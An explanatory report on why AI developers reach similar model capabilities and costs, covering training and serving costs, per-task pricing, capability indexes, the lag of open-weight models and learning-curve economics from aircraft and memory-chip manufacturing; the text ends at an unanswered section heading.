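# Why AI developers reach similar costs and capabilities

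## How language models are built and paid for, and three explanations of convergence

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China, develop these models and sell access to them. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, while the Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million in the twelve months to September 2025 (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Yet developers with such unequal resources keep releasing models of similar ability, often at similar cost to the user. Convergence is the narrowing of differences between developers in what their models can do, what the models cost, or both.

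### How a model is built and run

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has about a trillion parameters and is open-weight, meaning anyone can download them.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use this second stage to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in a long series of "thinking tokens" before answering. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used across both stages.

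Nearly all of these models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer is a stack of similar layers, each with two parts. The attention part updates each token using information from the tokens before it, giving more weight to the relevant ones. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately and usually contains most of the parameters.

Many recent models split the feed-forward part into many parallel blocks, called a mixture of experts, and a small routing component picks only a few of them for each token. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes DeepSeek V3 as having 256 experts in each such layer and using nine at a time, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Using fewer parameters lowers the cost because each one used adds roughly one multiplication and one addition per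 token.

Running a finished model for users also has two stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes them in detail in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). The chips first process the user's whole input in parallel and fill the KV cache, a store of intermediate results that lets the model refer back to earlier text without recomputing it. They then generate the output one token at a time, reading the model's parameters and the KV cache from memory again for each token. Memory speed therefore usually limits the second stage, while arithmetic speed limits the first.

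This is also why a busy service is cheaper to run per user than a quiet one. For Kimi K2.6, Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips must read 500 gigabytes of parameters for each output step, which takes about 0.9 milliseconds. One read serves every user whose request is in the same batch. In the simplest version of the calculation, adding users raises total output until there are about 870, when arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

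### Four costs that are easy to confuse

A model's "cost" can mean what the developer spends on the final training run, on the experiments before it, or on serving the model to users, or it can mean the price those users pay.

The final training run produces the version that the company releases. Outsiders can estimate its cost from the number of operations:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second of one chip × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × rental price per chip-hour

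The division gives the number of chip-hours, and multiplying that by the rental price gives the cost. For example, a hypothetical run of 10²⁴ operations might use Nvidia's H800, a chip with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the chips achieve a quarter of that peak and rent for $2 an hour, the run needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs around $2.2 million. Denain and Wu allow the share of peak achieved in pretraining to range from 15% to 35% and the rent from $1.50 to $3.00, and those two ranges alone can change the cost by more than a factor of four.

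A developer spends much more before that run than on it, paying for smaller trial runs, artificial training data and models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared estimated final-run costs with total R&D compute spending, using documents that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai filed when they went public. Final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without Hailuo, one expensive family of models. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on something other than the final runs for released models.

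Experiments use so much compute because ideas are hard to judge without testing them. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a process in which researchers supply ideas and compute is used to test them, so each input is only as useful as the other allows. The paper borrows a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45. By that formula, a company with ten times the R&D compute of a rival and an equal staff would progress about 2.8 times as fast.

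The compute used for a final training run can fall even as the total used for development rises. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more for developing GPT-5 as a whole, because the company's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Comparing the cost of a follower's final run with another developer's full budget can therefore make the follower look far more efficient than it is.

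Serving costs start when customers arrive and grow with use. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on serving them, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Development's share of spending then grew. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers.

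The price is what the company charges, and it need not follow any of the other three costs, so two companies can charge the same price while spending different amounts. Anthropic's 2025 figures imply that serving took about 60 cents of every dollar customers paid, and the rest fell far short of covering development. Competition can also push a price down quickly while the underlying technology changes little. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the per-token premium for reasoning models over ordinary ones fell from 83× to 0.51× within two quarters, and credits the fall to the arrival of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight reasoning model.

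### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

Companies usually quote prices per million tokens, with one rate for input and a higher one for output. What a user pays to complete a task depends on those rates and on how many tokens the task takes:

cost per task = (input price × input tokens) + (output price × output tokens)

Suppose that two invented models receive the same question, and that model B's price per token is five times model A's.

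| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $1 | $5 |
| Output price per million tokens | $4 | $20 |
| Input tokens | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens, including thinking | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Cost of the task | $0.05 | $0.05 |

Both answers cost five cents. If model A had needed 20,000 output tokens, its answer would have cost just over eight cents.

A model with a lower price per token can cost more to use if it generates more tokens. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash on one competition mathematics problem. Both reached the right answer by a similar route, but GPT-5.2 used 1,023 output tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used 12,335, nearly all of them thinking tokens. Gemini 3 Flash's price per output token was less than a quarter of GPT-5.2's, yet its answer cost 2.5 times as much.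 Across eight models and nine sets of tasks, the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of comparisons. In a later version of the paper with twelve sets of tasks, that share was 32%.

A cheaper model's extra tokens can also shrink a price gap without reversing it. *DuoCook* (2026) tests how well models plan and coordinate in a cooking game. Tokens for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost exactly twice as much as tokens for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but a *DuoCook* game with Astra cost only 17% to 72% more, depending on the setup.

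Several details make listed prices even harder to compare. Each developer splits text into tokens in its own way. In *Switchcraft* (2026), a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family needed about twice as many input tokens as OpenAI's models for the same text. Many providers discount input that their systems have recently processed, which matters a great deal for software agents that reread the same files at every step. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports one set of coding runs in which output was 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the bill. Buyers can often choose how much reasoning a model does, so one model may have several costs per task, and *The Price of Thinking* (2026) therefore treats each setting as a separate product. Some prices also depend on the length of the request or the time of day, as the accounts in *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) show. Cost per task includes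 all of these effects, provided that whoever measures it also checks whether the model did the task properly.

### What can converge

Developers can become more alike in capability (what their models can do), cost, architecture (how they design the models) or behaviour (how the models approach a task and what they tend to produce). Each kind of similarity can occur without the others, so it is risky to treat one as evidence of another, as people often do.

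The two models in the mathematics problem above were equally capable, at least on that question, but their costs differed. They also behaved differently, since one generated 25 times as many thinking tokens as the other. Models with equal scores can differ even more than this. If two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, they may fail on the same 20 questions or on entirely different ones. In the second case, one model is right and the other wrong on 40 questions.

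Developers can reach similar costs without reaching similar capabilities. Models A and B would both still cost five cents a task if B solved twice as many tasks as A. A company can also match a rival's price by accepting a thinner margin, without learning to build or run models more cheaply.

Many language models have similar architectures, but architecture is a poor guide to ability. Models from 2024 and 2025 far surpass GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, yet Raschka notes how closely they still resemble it in structure. OLMo 2, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, has much the same structure as Meta's Llama 3. It performed well for the compute used to train it, but OLMo models do not top the leaderboards. Models with different architectures can also perform similarly. Google's Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.1 were close competitors even though they handle attention differently. Ability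 also depends on data, training methods and scale, which developers often document poorly.

A model can pick up another model's habits without acquiring its skill. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, according to tests by the company Andon Labs. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's outputs, but Denain and Wu consider the mistaken name weak evidence of this, because the web now contains much AI-written text that any developer might collect by accident. Either way, the name doesn't show how well GLM-5 performs.

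### Three explanations

The learning account attributes convergence to accumulated experience. Developers get better at training, testing and serving models by doing it repeatedly, as manufacturers do with aircraft or solar panels. If the early lessons bring the largest gains, a newcomer improves faster than an established developer, and the gap between them shrinks.

According to the scarcity explanation, developers who are short of resources, chiefly chips, invent ways to use less of them. Epoch AI describes how a developer with little compute has reason to try risky ideas that might save a lot of it, whereas a leader with much larger training runs loses more when such an idea fails. These inventions would let a poorer developer keep up with a richer one.

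The shared-limits account attributes convergence to conditions that developers share. They use similar chips with similar memory bottlenecks and train their models on much of the same text, and those models improve with scale in similar ways. If these conditions leave only a few good designs, competent teams will arrive at similar ones even when they work independently.

The scarcity and shared-limits accounts are often both labeled "constraint-driven", but they have different implications. If scarcity drives convergence, the important efficiency gains should come first from developers who are short of chips, and should reduce the use of whatever those developers lack most. A developer that suddenly obtained plenty of chips would have less reason to keep looking for such gains. If shared limits drive convergence, rich and poor developers should settle on similar designs at around the same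 time. Extra chips for one company should change its designs rather little, while a new generation of hardware should shift everybody's designs together.

Copying can occur under any of the three accounts. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can learn from a leader: reading publications and hearing rumours, training on data generated by the leader's model (distillation), studying a model's behaviour to work out how its developer built it, or just finding out that something is possible. Under the learning account, copying passes one company's experience to another. Under the scarcity account, it lets a rich company adopt what a poor one invented, and it may also be the cheapest way for a poor company to save money. Under the shared-limits account, it shortens the search for a design that the follower would have found anyway. Similarity between two models is therefore weak evidence for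 any one account until somebody establishes which developer had the idea first and whether the other could have seen it.

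## How close developers are in capability and cost

A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions or tasks, works poorly for comparing many developers over several years, because strong models soon score near 100% on an easy test and weak models score near zero on a hard one. Researchers therefore use composite indexes, which combine scores from many benchmarks into one number.

### How many tests become one score

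The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Models need not have taken the same ones. Epoch borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which compares students who sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, WeirdML with a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI with a slope of 0.21. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

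A statistical fit estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the observed scores. On its own, a high score could mean a strong model or an easy test, but overlapping results help to separate the two. If models that do well elsewhere do badly on one benchmark, the fit gives that benchmark a higher difficulty, and success on it raises a model's estimated capability more. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes them by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found that estimated capabilities rise roughly in a straight line over time, even though the fit uses no information about release dates or training compute. This is some evidence that the scale tracks real progress.

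The index shares the flaws of the benchmark results it combines. Developers can choose to publish only their best results, so Epoch runs its own tests and collects results from independent leaderboards. Developers can also tune their models for well-known benchmarks, which may lead the index to overestimate some models, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Scores can also change when Epoch adds new results and refits the index. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while the October 2026 newsletter *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it 166. A lead of a point or two is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

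### From points to months

Epoch AI converted scores into a time lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test significance, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher than an earlier leader in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch treated it as having caught up.

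The average lag was four months, but that test favors the followers. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to exceed the leader's, the lag grew to six months.

The rule affects how far behind Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 appears to be. Kimi K2.6 came out in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). On the scores alone, the leaders had passed its level at least five months before its release. But the uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so under the generous test, Kimi K2.6 can count as having matched a later leader, which shortens its lag.

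The average gap in score over the same period was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. A rough calculation gives a similar lag. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). That is 1.6 points a month, so a gap of 8 points equals a lag of five months. If the leaders improved twice as fast, the same gap would equal a lag of only two and a half months. The lag can therefore fall while the gap in capability stays constant or even grows.

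An eight-point gap can mean a substantial difference in benchmark scores. If a benchmark's difficulty lies halfway between two models that are 8 points apart, the formula with ARC-AGI's slope predicts that the stronger model will score 70% and the weaker one 30%. With WeirdML's slope, it predicts 58% and 42%.

### Open-weight models trail by months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent measurement on a different scale, the Progress Index of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first reached its score to when the open-weight model's weights became public. Several flagship releases were two to six months behind at launch: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B by 71 days, Moonshot's Kimi K3 by 95, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

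On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day, as any lag does until a better open-weight model is released. Lags measured on launch day therefore understate how far behind users of open-weight models typically are. Epoch's average is a better guide because it covers every day in the period.

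Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports a similar result from another kind of data. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people. Using METR's results, Mozilla estimates that open-weight models trail closed models by about 4.4 months. On Mozilla's fit, the task length that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long.

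It is less clear whether the gap is still closing. In Mozilla's fit, the task length for open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, and if the trends for open-weight and leading models both continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Epoch's measurements do not support that projection. They show an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for early 2026. On 1 September 2026 the ECI gap was five points, below the average of eight, but the gap on a single day depends heavily on who released a model last. The safest reading is that open-weight developers have stayed several months behind the leaders, without clearly gaining on them.

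The true gap between open-weight models and the leading companies' models may be larger than measured. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public tests. The leading companies also hold back some of their most capable models. The lag varies by type of test, and Mantell and Stewart put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

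The open-weight lag also measures the gap between companies imperfectly, because a company can keep its best model closed and release the weights of a weaker one. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which Epoch scores at 140.8, two days before GPT-5, which it scores at 150.0. The lag doesn't measure the gap between the United States and China either, since the best American open-weight model in December, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Commentators who compare the two countries' developers tend to give longer lags. Dan Wang's essay in Freedom Frequency, *America and China*, puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind. Unlike Epoch's and Raschka's figures, neither estimate comes from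 measuring models on a common scale.

### The leading companies are nearly level

The evidence for convergence in capability is stronger at the very top. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for first place on the ECI in November 2026. Google was also close, as its Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the two leading models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

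Human judgments point the same way. On the Arena leaderboard, people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and the votes produce ratings like those of chess players. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives these ratings for March 2026:

| Developer | Best model's Arena rating | Points behind the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,503 | 0 |
| xAI | 1,495 | 8 |
| Google | 1,494 | 9 |
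| OpenAI | 1,481 | 22 |
| Alibaba | 1,449 | 54 |
| DeepSeek | 1,424 | 79 |
| Mistral AI | 1,416 | 87 |
| Meta | 1,335 | 168 |

Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means its model would win about 53% of their contests, by the Elo formula used in chess. In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 points, enough to win about three-quarters. Anthropic led the best Chinese model, whose developer is not in the table, by 39 points, enough to win about 56%.

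The best closed model's lead over the best open-weight model fell from 174 points in May 2023 to 7 in August 2024, then grew to 49 by March 2026. Meta's rating had been flat since early 2025, which shows that money and chips don't guarantee a place in the leading group. Meta partly caught up with Muse Spark, which Epoch scored at 155.1 in April 2026, about four points below OpenAI's best model that month.

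The AI Index also expresses these leads as percentages, such as 2.7% for the United States over China, and news reports have repeated them. These percentages mean very little because a chess-style rating has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink all the percentages without changing the predicted result of any contest. The ratings themselves also need some caution, because a developer may do well on Arena partly by adapting its models to the kind of contest Arena runs.

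Models with similar overall scores can also have different strengths. When Lee compared GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1, Astra scored two points higher overall but three points lower on software engineering. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a set of 206 professional tasks, but judged it bad at software engineering. They described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive.

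### What the same task costs

Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, a composite of nine evaluations, and records what each model costs per task when it runs them. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports the results from July 2026, with every model at its maximum reasoning setting:

| Model | Developer | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 60 | $2.75 |
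| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 57 | $0.95 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 51 | $0.47 |

Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol are a strong example of convergence. Kimi K3 comes from a startup with roughly 300 employees and GPT-5.6 Sol from one of the best-funded companies in the industry, yet the models are two index points apart and their costs are within 10% of each other.

Other pairs of models are close in capability but not in cost. Fable 5 scored one point more than Sol and cost 2.6 times as much. Claude Opus 4.8, which early assessments rated about level with Kimi K3, cost $1.80 per task against Kimi's $0.94, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Fable 5 cost almost six times as much as GLM-5.2. Two of the three most expensive models in this comparison are Anthropic's, so costs vary among American companies as well as between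 the United States and China.

Meta's models from later in 2026 show an even wider spread within one company. Artificial Analysis (2026), in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...*, gave Muse Wonder an index score of 44 and Muse Ember a score of 36, with Ember costing about a fiftieth as much per task. (Artificial Analysis changes the tests between versions of this index, so these scores may not be comparable with those from July.) Meta could evidently choose to trade some capability for a much lower cost, so a buyer comparing one company's flagship with another's budget model would learn little about which company is more efficient.

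Costs have also moved closer together partly because followers' models have become more expensive. Kimi K3 costs much more per task than earlier Chinese open-weight models. Dean Ball, who is not a neutral observer because he is head of strategic futures at OpenAI, found it "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla counts as the first rise in an open-weight model's list price. Over the longer run, the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply. Mozilla finds that the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, costs about a sixtieth of what such a model cost 45 months earlier. But followers who want to match the newest models seem to need larger models or more thinking tokens, which customers pay for.

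### Computing power has not converged

Developers still have very unequal resources. In its December 2026 report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, projects that the top five US developers will have about ten times the computing power of the top five Chinese developers. Estimates of the ratio between the two countries as a whole are similar or a little lower. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, gives nine to one, and Wang gives roughly seven to one. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which is also about seven to one.

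National chip totals are a rough guide to what developers can use. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip analysis firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips outside China, so counting only the chips inside the country overstates their shortage. Comparing developers avoids that problem if the estimates include rented chips.

The gap in investment is even wider. The Next Web (2026) reports that private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. This ratio is a less useful comparison of rival developers than the compute estimates, because private investment excludes government money and includes funding for many companies that never train a language model.

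Individual models show the same imbalance. Epoch estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 and that Alibaba used 4.8 × 10²⁴ to train a version of Qwen3. Both models were released in July 2025. Grok 4 took about a hundred times as much training compute, but it scored 147.4 on the ECI and Qwen3 scored 145.8, a difference well within the uncertainty of either score. GPT-5 used roughly eleven times as much compute as Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of it nearly six months later. Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and Qwen3 and Kimi K2.5 may look better on public benchmarks than they would on private ones. Neither problem seems large enough to eliminate a hundredfold difference.

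### Which similarities hold up

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have similarly capable models, at least among those they release. A wider group, including Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, has stayed within several months of them with far less computing power, and this most needs explaining. Cost per task is much less consistently similar. Some pairs of models, such as Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol, have similar costs, but many others don't, even when they come from companies with comparable resources.

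These cost comparisons all use the prices customers pay. Outsiders can't compare what the models cost to develop or serve. Epoch's dataset has training-compute estimates for many open-weight models, including 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but none for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek has reported a training cost, but outsiders have no matching figure for its American competitors' models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* finds that developers seldom document the chips they use for training and serving. Open weights don't solve the problem either. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it withheld the model's training data and methods and the number of parameters active for each token, which heavily affects serving cost. Kimi K3's 95 cents and Sol's $1.04 could therefore mean that the models are equally efficient, or that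 one company is accepting a much thinner margin than the other.

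## Learning by doing: how experience could bring developers together

The learning account comes from research on factories, where the cost of making a product tends to fall as a firm makes more of it. Economists have estimated how fast costs fall in aircraft plants, shipyards and chip factories, and how much firms learn from their rivals' experience. Convergence depends mainly on this learning between firms, because a firm that learns only from its own work has little chance of catching up with a more experienced competitor.

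### Wright's curve and Arrow's model

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour, materials and overheads needed for each aeroplane fell as cumulative production rose. The usual formula is:

C(x) = C₁ · x^(−b)

Here C₁ is the cost of the first unit, x is the number of units made so far, and b determines how steeply the cost falls. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The learning rate is the fraction saved per doubling, 1 − 2^(−b), as *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) explains. Wright's estimates led engineers to adopt a "20 percent learning curve", which corresponds to a b of about 0.32. If the first aircraft costs $100,000, the second costs $80,000, the fourth $64,000 and the eighth $51,200. The savings come quickly at first, but each further 20% reduction requires the plant to build as many aircraft as it has already built.

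Kenneth Arrow's 1962 paper, *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing*, turned this pattern into a theory of economic growth. It attributed technical progress to experience rather than to the passage of time, and Arrow called the trend projections that economists then used "basically a confession of ignorance". He measured experience by cumulative investment, the total number of machines that firms have ever built. In his model, each machine embodies what its makers knew when they built it and does not improve afterwards. The labour needed to run machine number G is proportional to G^(−n), so later machines need fewer workers. Because G includes every firm's machines, a newcomer who buys the latest one benefits from every firm's experience.

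According to *Arrow's 'Learning by Doing' and Complexity Economics*, Arrow chose investment partly because psychologists had found that people learn by solving new problems and gain little from repeating old ones. New machines keep creating new problems. But one case Arrow cited fits this choice badly, because output per work hour at the Horndal ironworks in Sweden rose by nearly 2% a year for 15 years without any new investment. Robert Solow's book *Learning from 'Learning by Doing'* later combined steady learning, linked to investment, with innovations that arrive at random and suddenly cut the labour requirement.

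### What could count as "doing" in AI

For a language model developer, at least four activities could count as experience, and they would rank companies differently.

A completed training run is the closest equivalent of a finished aircraft. A team that has trained a large model knows which settings made training unstable and how often chips failed. But developers complete few large runs, so a company that has completed five needs only five more to double its experience. Developers run far more small experiments, and final runs account for a minority of R&D compute at the companies that Denain and Wu examined. If experiments are the better measure of experience, companies with large research budgets gain it fastest, even if they have few customers.

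Engineers could learn from serving users how to batch requests and manage memory, which would lower the cost of serving without making the model more capable. User feedback could reveal where a model fails and provide training data for the next one. A company with a popular product would gain most from both. Developers of open-weight models are at a disadvantage because other companies can run those models on their own servers and keep what they learn.

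To be useful, experience also has to reach someone who can act on it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that the learning curve in chip-making came from deliberate work to raise yields and cut costs, rather than automatically from higher volume. By analogy, a developer could serve trillions of tokens and learn little unless engineers studied the results. This suggests that the number of experiments a developer runs is a better measure of its experience than the number of tokens it serves, although AI and chip-making may differ.

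### How much a follower must learn from the leader

Suppose a leader has produced 100 units and a follower 10, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts unit cost by 20%. If each learns only from its own output, the follower's unit cost is 10^0.32, or about 2.1, times the leader's.

The cost gap then depends on how much each firm produces. If both make another 10 units, the follower doubles its experience and cuts its cost by 20%, while the leader's cost falls by only 3%. The follower's cost is then about 1.7 times the leader's. Early lessons therefore help a newcomer catch up, but progress soon slows. To bring its cost within 10% of the leader's, the follower would have to make about 250 more units while the leader made no more than that. But the leader can use its lower costs to undercut the follower, so it will probably sell more. If both firms' cumulative output grows by the same percentage,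 the follower's cost stays at 2.1 times the leader's. Private learning alone should therefore give the leader a lasting advantage.

Spillovers, meaning knowledge that benefits a rival without full payment, change the result. Let a firm's effective experience be its own output plus a share s of its rival's:

effective experience = own output + s × rival's output

| Share s | Leader's effective experience | Follower's effective experience | Follower's cost ÷ leader's cost |
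|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 2.10 |
| 0.1 | 101 | 20 | 1.68 |
| 0.3 | 103 | 40 | 1.36 |
| 0.5 | 105 | 60 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 1.00 |

Even a small share, s = 0.1, doubles the follower's effective experience while adding just 1% to the leader's. But their costs become equal only at s = 1, when each firm learns as much from its rival's work as from its own.

Firms' costs are closer together in a crowded industry. If other firms have also made 300 units between them and s stays at 0.3, the leader's effective experience rises to 193 and the follower's to 130, so the follower's cost is only 1.14 times the leader's. An AI developer that can learn from half a dozen competitors may come close to the best of them, even if it learns only moderately from each.

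### What memory-chip makers learned from each other

The most useful estimate of s comes from memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) examines quarterly shipments from 1974 to 1992 by 32 makers of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of output may be faulty, and engineers can reduce that to under 10% by adjusting the manufacturing process.

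Irwin and Klenow had no data on individual firms' costs, so they inferred them from market prices and market shares. They assumed that all firms sell at the same price and that firms with lower costs sell more. They defined experience much as in the formula above, but with separate spillover shares for domestic and foreign rivals.

Costs fell by an average of 20% per doubling of experience, with estimates from 14% to 29% for different types of chip. The spillover share averaged 0.28 between firms in the same country and 0.32 between firms in different countries. A firm thus learned more than three times as much from making an additional chip itself as from a rival making one, and it made no clear difference whether the rival was in the same country. Japanese firms learned no faster than others, although many Americans then suspected that they did. With s at 0.3, the follower in the example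 above has costs 36% higher than the leader's. But an average of 18 firms made each type of chip, and if they had all been the same size, each would have gained about five-sixths of its effective experience from the others.

These estimates depend on how strongly buyers are assumed to respond to price. Other plausible assumptions give average spillover shares from about 0.2 to 0.4. The study also couldn't determine how knowledge spread between firms. Firms may have hired each other's engineers, or engineers may have traded information. Spillovers were no stronger between joint venture partners than between other firms.

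Experience with one generation of DRAM clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. When the industry moved to 64K chips, seven firms with no DRAM experience entered the market successfully, and five established firms left. If AI works the same way, a new kind of model could erase much of the leader's advantage. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) studied EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. It also found that firms learned mostly from their own experience, with significant spillovers between firms. Unlike with DRAM, however, experience carried over widely from one generation to the next.

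### Experience can fade

A leader may also lose experience. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses Lockheed's records of the labour that went into each of the 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners it built between 1970 and 1984. The hours for the first 112 aircraft fit a learning rate of about 30%, and the 112th took 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose as Lockheed built more aircraft, whereas Wright's curve predicts that they would keep falling.

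Benkard's explanation is that Lockheed lost experience when it lost workers. Its output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year, and the company could seldom rehire the same people after a layoff. Union rules let senior workers move into other jobs, so that one vacancy could set off as many as ten moves, each requiring retraining. Benkard therefore replaced cumulative output with a stock of experience that shrinks each month:

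experience this month = δ × experience last month + last month's output

The best estimate of δ was about 0.96, so 61% of the experience a firm has at the start of a year remains at the end. Adding this parameter to the model removed more than three-quarters of its squared error. Experience also carried over only partly to a version of the aircraft with a shorter fuselage. The two versions shared about 70% of production tasks.

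Forgetting also helps followers catch up. At the rate Benkard estimated, only about 9% of a head start in experience remains after five years. A follower that matched the leader's current output would eventually have nearly the same experience, even if it learned nothing from the leader.

The evidence for forgetting is mixed, though. Earlier researchers had reported it in wartime American shipyards, but Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records and found much lower rates, possibly zero. Much of Lockheed's rate may come from its layoffs and seniority rules. An AI developer can keep code and experiment logs after people leave, which should limit forgetting. But even stored lessons about a training method lose their value when the developer abandons that method.

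### Is it experience, or just time?

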